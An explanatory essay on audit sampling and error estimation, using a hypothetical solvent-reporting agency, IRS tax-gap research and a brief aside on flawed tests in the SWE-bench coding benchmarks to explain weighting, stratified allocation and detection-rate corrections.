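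In Italy, researchers had data only from targeted audits, and the tax authority keeps its selection criteria secret. Tagliaferri, Scacciatelli and Alaimo Di Loro (2020), in *VAT Tax Gap Prediction*, studied 2.3 million small firms and self-employed people, of whom the authority had audited 18,718, or 0.82%, for 2011. They first trained a model to estimate each firm's probability of audit from tax records, including its declared turnover and line of business. They then trained a second model on the audited cases to predict firms' true turnover, weighting each case by one divided by its estimated probability of audit. A firm with a 1% chance of audit therefore counted ten times as much as one with a 10% chance.

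The audited firms had failed to declare 23% of their turnover. The model estimated 30% for a sample of 64,207 firms that included all the audited ones, which implies about 36% for the unaudited firms in the sample. The audits therefore gave too low a rate for the sample as a whole, the opposite of the bias in the solvent example. The authority had favoured large firms, which hid more euros on average but a smaller share of their turnover.

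These estimates rely on the tax records containing everything that affected both a firm's chance of audit and its honesty. If inspectors acted on tips, the method fails for the same reason as the analyst without the receipts. An older model that the authority already used gave almost the same answer, 29.8%, but it learned from the same audits, so the agreement is weak support. The ranges that the new method gave for individual audited firms should have contained the true turnover about 90% of the time and did so only 30% of the time. (They allowed for uncertainty about the average of similar firms, not for differences between those firms.)

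Tagliaferri and colleagues also tested the method on Brazilian housing data, where they could hide the property tax on most homes and then check the predictions. The method was far more accurate than the older model. However, the homes they treated as "audited" included a random 5% of all the homes, and the Italian tax data had no such random group.

The same problem arises in audits of tests for AI models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems on which AI developers have widely reported their models' scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, were flawed, mostly because their tests could reject correct solutions. This means that at least about 16% of the full 500 are flawed.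 The true rate may be higher, since the audit left out the other 362 problems. Reviewing problems that a model repeatedly fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it is likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

OpenAI later audited a similar set, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks, and engineers judged 249 of them broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of all tasks are broken. This estimate in effect counts every unflagged task as sound.

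### Errors that look normal

With a cutoff of 7 tonnes, the solvent agency misses 15 of the 50 wrong reports. Some come from firms that use a lot of solvent but report an ordinary amount. A firm that used 15 tonnes per 1,000 units and reported 9 left out 40% of its solvent use, yet about 290 accurate reports look more suspicious. Firms that learn the cutoff can deliberately underreport in this way.

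An error that every filer makes is even harder to find this way, because it shifts the average that the agency uses for comparison. Suppose a confusing instruction leads all 1,000 firms to leave out recycled solvent, so every figure is 20% lower. The average and the standard deviation both shrink by 20%. A rule that flags reports more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average would select the same firms as before, although every report is now wrong. Comparing each firm with its own past would reveal a drop in the first year only. Random audits would reveal the error at once, because auditors would find it in report after report.

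OpenAI found a shared error of this kind in SWE-bench Verified. It probed three models from different developers, and all of them could reproduce solutions or exact details of some problems, a sign that they had seen these in training. Comparing the models' scores would not have revealed this, since all three had the same advantage.

Tax returns contain many common errors too. In the 2001 study, the error rate for cash gifts to charity was 45%. Earlier random audits had shown that many taxpayers claimed children or other dependents they weren't entitled to claim. One extra child doesn't make a tax return an outlier. The IRS recommended that Congress require a social security number for each dependent, and in 1987, the first year of the requirement, taxpayers claimed 7 million fewer dependents.

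## How can random and targeted audits give one unbiased estimate?

The solvent agency can combine random and targeted audits. Suppose its trigger flags 50 of the 1,000 reports. The agency audits all 50 and finds 20 wrong. It uses its other 95 audits on a random sample of the 950 unflagged reports and finds three wrong.

Because the agency has checked every flagged report, it can simply count those 20 errors. But it has checked only a tenth of the unflagged reports, so each error it found there stands for about ten. The estimate is

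20 + 3/0.1 = 50 wrong reports

or 5.0%. Lumping all the audits together would give 23 wrong out of 145, or 15.9%. That is far too high, because flagged reports make up a third of the audits but only a twentieth of all reports.

Only the random audits add sampling error. If p is the share of them that turned out wrong (3/95), the standard error of the total is

950 × √( 0.9 × p(1 − p) / 94 )

where 0.9 is the share of unflagged reports that the agency left unaudited. This comes to about 16 reports, or 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval would run from 18 to 82 wrong reports, which can't be right at the lower end, since the agency has already found 23. An exact calculation gives 27 to 102, or 2.7% to 10.2%.

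A purely random sample of 145 reports would have had a standard error of 1.7 points and found about seven wrong reports. The combined design found 23 and was no less precise, because the trigger flagged many of the wrong reports and the agency audits every flagged report. If the flagged reports had been no more likely to be wrong than the rest, the standard error would have been about 2.0 points.

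### Weighting each audit by its chance of selection

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, extends this calculation to any set of selection chances. Each report i has an inclusion probability πᵢ, the chance, fixed before selection, that the agency audits it. Let yᵢ be 1 if the report is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimated number of wrong reports is

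Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

summed over the audited reports. A flagged report has a probability of 1 and counts once if it is wrong. An unflagged report has a probability of 0.1 and counts ten times. To estimate tonnes instead of reports, the agency lets yᵢ be the number of tonnes in error.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the agency might draw equals the true total. For example, the agency has a one-in-ten chance of drawing a wrong report that the trigger missed. It counts ten wrong reports if it draws that report and none if it doesn't, so on average it counts one, which is correct. More generally, let Iᵢ be 1 if the agency audits report i and 0 if it doesn't. The average value of Iᵢ is πᵢ, so the average of Σ yᵢIᵢ/πᵢ over all 1,000 reports is Σ yᵢπᵢ/πᵢ, or Σ yᵢ.

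The estimate is unbiased even if the trigger is bad, but a bad trigger wastes audits and widens the margin of error. The agency could also use more than two groups, perhaps auditing every report in the most suspicious group, 30% in a middle group and 5% in the rest. If it samples firms in proportion to the solvent they use, a small firm that had a 6% chance of selection counts about 17 times when it is selected.

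The method is weaker when some reports have a very small chance of being audited, because one unusual result can then count hundreds of times. The number of audits can also vary by chance if an agency runs a separate lottery for each report, as the IRS does. With a 10% chance for each unflagged report, the solvent agency might end up with 110 random audits instead of 95. If four of those found a wrong report, the estimate would be 20 + 40 = 60 wrong reports out of 1,000, or 6.0%. But the weights of all the audited reports would add up to 1,150, more than the 1,000 reports that exist. The Hájek version of the estimator divides by that sum instead, giving 5.2%. This version is no longer exactly unbiased, but it has a smaller variance. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on correcting error-prone data with a small audited sample, uses it in its experiments.

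### Unknown chances, moving triggers and hunches

Every report needs a known, nonzero chance of being audited. If inspectors never visit firms on remote islands, the estimate leaves out errors there, and neither weighting nor auditing more firms elsewhere can correct for that. An unknown chance is just as bad. IRS examiners use their own judgement to decide which high-scoring returns to audit, so nobody can calculate the probability that a given return gets an operational audit.

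The agency also has to set its trigger before it sees any results. Suppose the agency notices after the audits that the three wrong unflagged reports all came from firms that had recently changed owners. It adds ownership changes to the trigger and reclassifies the three reports as flagged. Each now counts once instead of ten times, and the estimate falls from 50 wrong reports to 23. The new rule may be excellent, but the agency should wait until the following year to introduce it.

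Auditors will still want to act on hunches. Say an inspector adds ten unflagged reports because of tips, and five are wrong. If the agency treats them as part of its random sample, it has eight errors in 105 audits, which projects to 72 wrong reports among the 950 and 92 overall. The solution depends on when the inspector names the ten reports:

- If she names them before the random draw, the agency can make them a separate group, audit all of them and count each error once. It then draws its random sample from the other 940.
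- If she names them after the draw, the agency should leave them out of the estimate. The 95 random audits already represent all 950 unflagged reports, including her ten, so adding the five errors would count some of them twice. They do raise the number of confirmed errors from 23 to 28.

The agency therefore needs to record when and why it selected each report, whether by rule, lottery or hunch. It should also record the reports that inspectors skipped. An inspector who replaces a dull-looking firm in the random sample with a more interesting one removes a report that was probably right and adds one chosen on a hunch.

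An agency that has already audited firms on hunches may want to save money by reusing those audits. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) shows how to build a balanced sample around audits that were chosen selectively. Within each background group, such as small firms, the chance of being audited must not depend on what the firm reported. Suppose inspectors have audited 20 of the 200 small firms that reported low solvent use and three of the 300 that reported normal use. Auditing another 27 firms that reported normal use would bring both shares to 10%. The method measures the remaining imbalance with a statistic called the deviance, which is zero when the shares match. A computer then searches for the additions and removals that make the deviance as small as possible, within the auditor's limits on how many audits to add and how many old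 ones to discard.

Boeschoten and colleagues used this method to plan an audit of a register of business establishments that feeds into energy statistics. But it balances only what is in the agency's records, so, like the Italian turnover estimates, it fails if inspectors acted on tips.

### How many audits should each group get?

Auditing every flagged report is good for enforcement, but it isn't the most precise way to estimate the error rate. The allocation that minimises the standard error is known as Neyman allocation. It gives each group h a share of the audits in proportion to its size, N_h, times the standard deviation of results within it, S_h:

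n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

A group should get more audits if it is large or if its members' audit results vary a lot. When each result is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. This is highest when p is 50% and zero when every member is wrong, in which case one audit gives the same estimate as a hundred.

| Group | Reports | Error rate | S_h | N_h × S_h | Audits out of 145 |
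|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 40% | 0.49 | 24.5 | 19 |
| Unflagged | 950 | 3.2% | 0.175 | 166 | 126 |

If only the estimate mattered, the agency should audit just 19 of its 50 flagged reports. The standard error would fall from about 16 reports to 14.5. But the agency would typically find 12 wrong reports rather than 23, and would leave 31 suspicious firms unaudited. For most agencies, the gain in precision would not be worth that loss.

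The formula is more useful when errors differ greatly in size. If the agency is estimating missing tonnes, the standard deviation among large firms may be a hundred times that among small ones, and an agency following the formula will often audit every large firm. If audit costs differ between groups, the agency divides each group's N_h × S_h by the square root of its cost per audit. If audits in one group cost four times as much, that group's allocation is halved, before the agency rescales all the allocations to fit its budget.

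The agency has to guess the error rates in advance, usually from last year's audits. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the agency still knows every report's chance of selection. *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* (2018) reports that an auditor who projects the results with a ratio can find the best dividing lines between groups of claims without guessing the error rate, as long as that rate is the same for claims of every size.

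### Letting a model predict and audits correct it

A trigger uses a model's predictions only to choose audits. The difference estimator uses them in the estimate as well. The agency adds up the model's predictions for every report, then uses random audits to measure how far off the model is. If ŷᵢ is the prediction for report i, the estimated total is

Σ ŷᵢ (all reports) + Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / πᵢ (audited reports)

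Suppose a model uses suppliers' delivery records to predict how much solvent each of the 950 unflagged firms left out, and its predictions add up to 400 tonnes. For the 95 firms in the random sample it predicted 38 tonnes, but auditors found 50. The sample is a tenth of the firms, so the agency multiplies the 12-tonne shortfall by ten and adds the resulting 120 tonnes to the 400, for an estimate of 520 tonnes.

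This estimate is unbiased for the same reason as before. On average, the correction equals the true total minus the predicted total, so the predictions cancel out, however bad they are. A good model improves precision, because random selection now affects only the correction. If the gaps between prediction and truth vary half as much as the true amounts, the standard error halves, which would otherwise take about four times as many audits. A model with no predictive skill can make the estimate less precise than using no model.

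The agency shouldn't train the model on the audits it uses for the correction. A flexible model can fit the 95 audited firms almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the other 855, and the correction would then come out near zero. Training on last year's audits would be safer.

Rare errors can also make the estimate look more precise than it is. If the model predicts zero for nearly every firm, and none of the 95 sampled firms left anything out, both the correction and its calculated standard error will be close to zero, even though a few large cheats could be among the unaudited firms. Ratio estimates have a similar weakness. *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* concludes that they are likely to beat simple projection when each claim is either entirely right or entirely wrong, but warns that their confidence intervals may contain the true total less often than the stated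 confidence level.

### Testing a combined design on tax audits

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both recover a lot of tax and estimate how much was missing. The team came from Stanford University, the IRS and the University of Chicago. It designed a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), which keeps a lottery in the selection but tilts the odds towards suspicious returns. With a budget of 600 audits a year, it works as follows:

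1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. The team used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gave it 500 pieces of information per return.
2. The agency audits the returns with the highest predictions outright. In the two best settings these took 80% of the budget, or 480 audits.
3. A formula turns each remaining prediction r into a risk weight. One version is 1/(1 + exp(−α(r − κ))), where κ is the 600th highest prediction. A small α makes the weights nearly equal, while a large one concentrates them on the riskiest returns.
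4. The computer sorts the returns into bins with similar weights. Each bin must hold at least 120 returns, the number of audits still to allocate.
5. Each bin gets a probability in proportion to its average weight. The agency can set a minimum, which the team calls a trim, so that it doesn't neglect the low-risk bins.
6. The agency draws a bin 120 times using these probabilities, and each time picks a return at random from that bin.
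7. After the audits, the agency applies the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It then retrains the model on the new results for the next year.

In step 6, a return's chance of selection is 120 times its bin's probability, divided by the number of returns in the bin. If a high-risk bin has a probability of 60% and contains 300 returns, each return has a 24% chance of selection, so each audited return counts about four times. In a low-risk bin with a probability of 5% and 8,000 returns, the chance is 0.075%, so each audited return counts 1,333 times. With a single bin, ABS would match the solvent agency's design.

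To test ABS against a known answer, the team treated the IRS's random research audits for 2006 to 2014, between 12,756 and 15,635 a year, as the whole population of taxpayers. Each method had access to all the returns but was given audit results only for the 600 it selected each year. Results arrived after a delay, so every method selected audits at random for the first two years. The team repeated the test 20 times, each with a different random 80% of the returns.

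It compared ABS with several alternatives. Greedy selection audits the 600 returns with the highest predictions and uses the model to estimate the average for everyone. Epsilon-greedy selection picks each return at random with a small probability, here 10%, and otherwise picks the return with the highest prediction. For epsilon-greedy, the team estimated the average in two ways, once from the model and once from only the random audits. In the table, bias is the average gap between the estimate and the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of that gap across the 20 runs, both as a percentage of the truth.

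| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4 | 38.3% |
| ABS-1 | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 | 37.6% |
| ABS-2 | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5 | 38.3% |

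ABS found more than three times as much tax as random selection and nearly as much as greedy selection. The confidence intervals for the five methods that found over $40 million overlap, so the differences between them may be due to chance. ABS also audited fewer taxpayers who owed no additional tax. The difference between ABS's 0.4% bias and random selection's 1.5% doesn't show that ABS is more accurate, because both methods are unbiased in theory and 20 runs are too few to average out all the random variation.

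The drawback of ABS is a much less stable estimate. ABS-1 had a standard deviation of 31.0, against 14.7 for a random sample, because it left only 120 audits to represent everyone outside the top 480. The variance was about 2.8 times that of a random sample for ABS-2 and 4.4 times for ABS-1. Henderson and colleagues write that their best settings keep the variance to only 1.7 times that of a random sample, but 1.7 is the ratio of the standard deviations for ABS-2 and random selection (24.5 to 14.7), which must be squared to give the ratio of variances.

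### Is an unbiased estimate worth the extra spread?

An unbiased estimate can be further from the truth than a biased one. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and spread into one typical error, was 34.2% for ABS-1 and 26.8% for ABS-2, but 21.5% for greedy selection and 10.5% for epsilon-greedy with the model's estimate. The last of these was the best choice for getting the closest estimate for a single year.

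Henderson and colleagues reject it because it comes with no guarantee, which they consider unacceptable for many public uses. Guidelines from the White House budget office in 2018 required agencies to make "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments, though a 2021 version gave them more discretion. The bias would also be hard to detect in practice. The team could measure the 6.1% bias only because it already had audits of everyone. A real agency wouldn't know whether its model was off by 6% or 60%, and the bias could persist for years. Averaging several years of results reduces random spread but not a steady bias. Combining three years, as the IRS began doing with its random audits in 2006, would cut a spread of 31 to about 18 if the years were independent.

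The model's estimates had low spread because they reused information from earlier years, while ABS started afresh each year. Henderson and colleagues suggest that future versions of ABS could use a model to reduce the spread. The difference estimator is an obvious way to do this because it would keep the estimate unbiased.

Epsilon-greedy selection, a simpler split between random and targeted audits, did nearly as well as ABS. With 20% of the audits random, it found $38.7 million in tax, and its estimates had a spread of 29.9. ABS-1 found about 7% more tax with a similar spread. With 40% random, epsilon-greedy found only $33.1 million, but its spread fell to 20.6. Both epsilon-greedy versions estimated the average from the random audits alone, whereas the solvent agency also counts each flagged report once. An agency with few statisticians could reasonably prefer to keep the two groups separate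 because that method is easier to explain.

The targeted audits improved the predictions. When the team trained its model on random audits alone, the total tax found fell by between $1.3 million and $6.2 million. This suggests that the IRS might be giving up some revenue by keeping its operational audits out of the data behind its main risk score, although the team warns that adding them carelessly could make existing biases worse.

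The trial simplified the IRS's work in important ways by treating every audit as equally expensive and ignoring the deterrent effect of audits. It also capped the largest 1% of adjustments, and it counted refunds as zero, so the estimates covered only understated tax. The results were similar with a budget of 1,000 audits. In a separate test on survey data about incomes, ABS again had little bias, and its selections were worth 6% to 9% less than those of the best method.

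### What the IRS has done since

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating the results of this and related research into its selection methods but would not use any of the paper's models directly. GAO's *Tax Gap*, published in 2024, describes a new design for the IRS's research audits that closely resembles ABS, though GAO doesn't use that name.

The IRS selected 4,000 of the 2019 returns by its traditional method and another 4,000 with AI models. For the AI selection, it first draws 1,500 returns at random from subgroups, which it forms according to how much a return might reveal about new kinds of misreporting. Every return has some chance of being drawn. It then selects, from the remaining returns, 2,500 whose filers are likely to owe a lot more tax. The IRS dropped this second step for 2020 returns because of a pandemic backlog and resumed it for 2021 returns.

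The 2,500 targeted audits may add little to an estimate for the whole country. The solvent agency's flagged reports were 5% of all reports, but 2,500 returns are only about 0.002% of the roughly 140 million that Americans file. If the IRS simply takes the riskiest 2,500, their results describe only those returns, and the national estimate depends almost entirely on the other 1,500 audits. The targeted audits would be more useful if the IRS picked returns at random from a much larger high-risk group and recorded each return's chance of being picked.

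IRS officials told GAO that they expect the smaller samples to make the overall estimate less certain. The random audits used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The redesigned sample has had fewer than 500. To make up for the smaller samples, the IRS is looking for ways to add results from its operational audits. Slides from the Tax Policy Center's *IRS-TPC Research Conference* (2022) include work on this by four IRS researchers, one of whom, Alex Turk, also worked on ABS. Because the probability that a return is selected for an operational audit isn't known, the researchers rely on "statistical controls for bias".

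Nobody outside the IRS can yet tell whether the new design works better. The IRS stopped using the traditional method after the 2019 returns, before it had the results to compare the two. The online summary of GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) lists the evaluation plan as incomplete, and officials said in May 2025 that they had paused work on a process for validating the models. Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials also warned that fewer audits would leave less data for retraining the models.

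The public estimates are also out of date. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson points out that the projection for 2022 still draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The IRS had delayed the next update, due in autumn 2025, while its chief executive reviewed the method.

### Building on someone else's audits

An agency can also stretch its budget by checking a sample of audits someone else has already done. In *A two‐phase sampling scheme with applications to auditing*, Barnett, Haworth and Smith (2001) studied this for the UK's National Audit Office. An organisation's internal auditors test a fairly large random sample of its transactions. The National Audit Office then retests some of these transactions and combines the two sets of results.

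Suppose an industry association's auditors check a random 400 of the 1,000 solvent reports and judge 32 wrong and 368 right. The agency retests a random half of the "wrong" reports and a random eighth of the "right" ones:

| Association's verdict | Reports | Retested | Wrong on retest | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 32 | 16 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Right | 368 | 46 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
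| Total | 400 | 62 | 14 | | 40 |

The association's own figure for the error rate was 8%, but the combined estimate is 40 out of 400, or 10%, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the agency had ignored the association and audited 62 random reports, the standard error would have been about 3.7 points. The agency would have needed about 95 audits of its own to match the combined design's standard error.

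Barnett and colleagues found a fairly simple way to estimate the error rate by maximum likelihood, which picks the rate that would make the observed results most probable. In the solvent example, this also gives 10%. They found no single best method for estimating the amount of money in error, so they proposed three and compared them in simulations of different audit conditions.

Retesting can correct the association's mistaken verdicts but not a biased choice of reports. If the association had picked 400 firms that report carefully, the agency would get a sound estimate for those 400 and learn little about the other 600. The agency should therefore draw the first sample itself, or at least watch the draw. It should also keep its choice of retests secret until the association has handed in its verdicts, so that the association can't take extra care over those reports. Even with these precautions,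 the calculation assumes that the agency's own verdicts are correct.

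## What happens when the auditor misses errors?

An audit counts only the errors that the auditor finds. Suppose 83 of the 1,000 solvent reports are wrong, but inspectors notice only 60% of the wrong reports they examine. If they audited all 1,000, they would find about 50 wrong reports and estimate an error rate of about 5%, when the true rate is 8.3%. A random sample would give the same estimate on average. Random selection prevents bias in the choice of reports, but it can't correct for errors that the inspectors overlook.

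### Correcting for the detection rate

The detection rate is the share of real errors in audited reports that the auditor finds. If the agency knows the detection rate is 60%, it can divide the 5% error rate it measured by 0.6 to recover the true error rate of 8.3%.

Auditors also make false findings, failing reports that are correct. If inspectors do this to 1% of correct reports, the estimate drops to about 6.8%. At that rate, 68 of the 1,000 reports are wrong. The inspectors would find 41 of them and wrongly fail about 9 of the other 932, again giving 50 failed reports.

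In general, let q be the share of audited reports that the auditor judges wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct reports that the auditor wrongly fails. If the true error rate is p, then on average

q = dp + f(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

The table shows the estimated error rate when auditors judge 5% of reports wrong.

| Detection rate | No false findings | 1% false findings |
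|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 21.1% |

Even a low rate of false findings matters, because correct reports far outnumber wrong ones. If inspectors wrongly failed 5% of correct reports, they would measure a 5% error rate in an industry with no errors.

Agencies seldom know their detection rate, and that uncertainty can matter more than sample size. When the solvent agency found seven wrong reports in 145 random audits, its 95% interval for the error rate was 2.2% to 9.3%. With a detection rate of exactly 60% and no false findings, the interval becomes roughly 3.7% to 15.5%. If the agency knows only that the detection rate is between 40% and 80%, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 23%. More audits would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't narrow the range of possible detection rates.

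Missed errors also make it harder to catch any wrong reports. If 5% of reports are wrong and auditors recognise every error, 59 random audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong report. If auditors recognise only 60% of errors, the chance falls to 83%, and the agency needs 99 audits to restore it to 95%. When 100 random audits find nothing, the upper limit for the error rate is about 5% at the 60% detection rate, compared with 3% if auditors recognise every error.

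When detection rates differ between groups, the group with fewer errors can have the higher measured error rate. Suppose 10% of small firms and 15% of large firms file wrong reports, and inspectors catch 90% of the errors in small firms' simple books but only 30% of those in large firms' complicated ones. The measured error rates would be 9% for small firms and 4.5% for large ones, and the agency might send its next inspectors to the small firms. Changes in the detection rate can also make trends misleading. If better training for inspectors raised the detection rate from 40% to 60%, the measured error rate would rise by half even if the reports were no worse.

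### Testing the auditors

An agency can estimate its detection rate by having a better auditor repeat some of the audits. Suppose inspectors audit a random 400 solvent reports and judge 20 wrong and 380 right. An expert with more time rechecks a random 100 of the 380 and finds three errors. The agency scales this up to about 11 missed errors among the 380, as with the retests of the industry association's audits. If the inspectors' 20 findings are all sound, about 31 of the 400 reports are wrong, or 7.9%, and the detection rate is 20 out of 31, or about 64%.

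However, three errors are too few for a precise estimate. An exact 95% interval for the number of missed errors runs from 4 to 29, which corresponds to a detection rate between 41% and 83%.

*Double Checking for Two Error Types* develops the statistics of such rechecks, building on work by Moors and colleagues (2000). They assumed that auditors could miss errors but never make false findings, and derived a maximum likelihood estimate and an upper confidence limit for the error rate. The later paper allows for false findings too, so the expert also has to recheck some of the reports that the inspectors failed. It also adds a Bayesian version that combines the audit results with a prior belief about the rates. This could help an agency that can do only a few rechecks but knows its inspectors well, though the estimate then depends partly on the prior belief.

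Both methods assume that the second auditor, an expert, never makes a mistake. If she also misses errors, the corrected rate is still too low. She is likely to miss the same errors as the inspectors, because neither can detect a storage tank that appears in nobody's books.

The agency could also test its inspectors by preparing 20 realistic sets of books with one known error in each and mixing them in with ordinary desk work. If the inspectors find 12 of the 20 errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81%. A measured error rate of 5% would then correspond to a true rate between 6% and 14%, before allowing for sampling error in the 5% itself. Adding some correct sets would let the agency measure false findings as well.

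The test's accuracy depends on the planted errors, and an official who invents them will probably think of the kinds that inspectors already look for. Planting an error in a real factory is also hard, and inspectors who suspect a test may work more carefully than usual.

### Comparing examiners with each other

IRS officials told GAO that field tests of the detection rate are difficult because the agency cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. Instead, the IRS uses detection-controlled estimation (DCE), which infers how much examiners miss from the differences between them. The method goes back to work by the economist Jonathan Feinstein, including a 1991 paper on tax evasion and its detection.

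Suppose an agency uses a lottery to assign 50 firms to each of three inspectors, who audit the firms' solvent reports. The first finds six wrong reports, the second four and the third two. Because the lottery gave them similar firms, the differences suggest that some inspectors are missing errors. If the first inspector found every error, the true error rate is 12%. Together the three found 12 errors in 150 reports, or 8%, so under that assumption they detected about 67% of errors on average.

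Some of the difference will be luck. If all three inspectors were equally good and each failed 8% of reports on average, at least one would still fail six or more about half the time. A model has to separate skill from chance, which takes many audits per examiner. The IRS generally requires an examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income before it estimates how much of that income the examiner misses. It then raises the amounts examiners found to what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found, while controlling for other differences between the cases.

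According to GAO's 2024 review, the adjustment nearly doubled the estimate of tax lost each year through individuals' underreporting in 2014 to 2016, from $145 billion to $278 billion. Examiners had found about 52% of what the IRS thinks the best examiner would have found. For sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion. The whole tax gap, which also includes other taxes, late payments and people who file no return, was $496 billion a year. More than a quarter of it was therefore individual income tax that no examiner had found.

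IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether DCE's estimates are too high or too low. If every examiner, including the best, misses the same kind of evasion, the estimate is too low. If some examiners wrongly disallow legitimate claims, their mistakes may become the standard to which DCE raises everyone else's results. Comparisons between examiners can also be misleading if managers give the most suspicious cases to their best examiners.

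GAO mainly criticized the IRS for not investigating why its examiners apparently miss so much income. The statisticians didn't tell the audit division where DCE suggested that examiners were missing income, and its officials were unfamiliar with the method. GAO suggested checking whether the apparent misses varied with examiners' experience or pay grade. The findings could improve training and confidence in the estimate.

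In an IRS pilot, two groups of examiners separately reviewed the same sample of returns from people with incomes above $30 million. One group came from the division that conducts the random audits, and the other specialised in the very wealthy. The two groups generally identified different potential problems. Detection-controlled estimation (DCE) can't account for the problems the specialists noticed if ordinary examiners never find them.

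The IRS's smaller research samples will make the method harder to use, because fewer examiners will have 15 comparable returns. TIGTA (2025) also found that the IRS has no formal process for internal or external review of its tax-gap estimates. Staff review the estimates but don't document the reviews.

According to GAO, the IRS reported in July 2025 that it was working with an outside group on a new way to estimate undetected evasion and planned to use it in a publication due in summer 2026. Johnson, who started the research programme behind this work while at the IRS, asked Congress in 2021 for better measurement of what audits miss. He supports a review of the methods but argues that it shouldn't delay the regular estimates.

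### What random audits missed about the richest taxpayers

The best evidence that a large random sample can badly mislead comes from audits of the highest-income Americans. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105,167 random IRS audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that people failed to report 4.0% of their true income overall. The figure was 4% to 5% for most income groups, but only 0.6% for the richest 0.01%.

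Either the very rich were unusually honest or examiners were missing most of their evasion. To find out which, the team first compared the random audits with the IRS's targeted ones. In an average year the IRS ran targeted audits on about 17% of the top 0.01% and found evasion equal to at least 1.2% of the tax the whole group owed. That figure is a minimum for the group's evasion, yet the random audits implied a rate of less than 0.05%. The random estimate for such a small group is imprecise, so chance alone could explain the gap. But if the targeted audits had found as much as half of the group's evasion, the true total would be twice the minimum, and the random audits are precise enough to rule out a total that high.

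Other data showed where the missing income was. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on hidden offshore accounts. It took legal action against foreign banks and, from 2009, ran a programme that let taxpayers come forward and avoid prosecution. Guyton and colleagues matched 50,020 participants in this programme to their tax returns. The IRS had audited some of them at random before they came forward, so those audits provided a rough test of the detection rate, much as planted errors would. Examiners had checked the foreign-account reporting of 98 of these people and flagged fewer than five.

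That test is small, and it makes the examiners look worse than they were, because someone they had already caught had no reason to join the programme later. The team therefore also looked at all the random audits, in which examiners almost never found an undeclared offshore account, even among the rich. Yet nearly 7% of the top 0.01% either joined the programme or reported an account in a tax haven for the first time during the crackdown.

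The other large gap was in "pass-through" businesses, whose profits count as their owners' income for tax purposes. These businesses provided about 45% of the income that the richest group reported. In a random audit of an owner, examiners usually checked whether the owner had copied the business's figures correctly, but rarely checked the business's own tax return. They found that owners had failed to report 4.6% of this income, compared with 37% for sole proprietors, whose books they did examine.

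A separate programme had audited a random sample of 4,515 returns for 2003 and 2004 from S corporations, a type of pass-through business. Examiners found that the businesses had failed to report 19.5% of their true net income. Even these audits may have missed the more sophisticated schemes. The measured underreporting rate was only about 5% among large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1%, but wealthy owners of large S corporations were especially likely to disclose later that they had used an offshore insurance arrangement that the IRS considers abusive.

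DCE can't correct for these gaps because it assumes that the best examiners find everything. Hardly any examiner found offshore accounts, and whether examiners checked a business's books depended mostly on audit procedures and the type of business.

### How large should the adjustment be?

Guyton and colleagues had no random sample in which auditors had found all the offshore and pass-through evasion, so they calculated low, benchmark and high estimates from different assumptions about its size. For example, they assumed that Americans held $750 billion, $1,058 billion or $1,500 billion in tax havens in 2007, and that pass-through businesses failed to report 19.5%, 20% or 26% of their business income. The table shows the results for the 1% of people with the highest incomes.

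| Measure for the top 1% | Without the added evasion | Low | Benchmark | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true income unreported, without DCE | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Share of true income unreported, with DCE | 12.4% | 14.1% | 17.1% | 21.8% |
| Share of the nation's unreported income, without DCE | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

The added evasion raises the national total of unreported income, before DCE, by only 11% to 29%, but it has a much larger effect on estimates of who evades. The random audits are therefore almost good enough for an agency that only wants the national total, but not for one deciding whom to audit.

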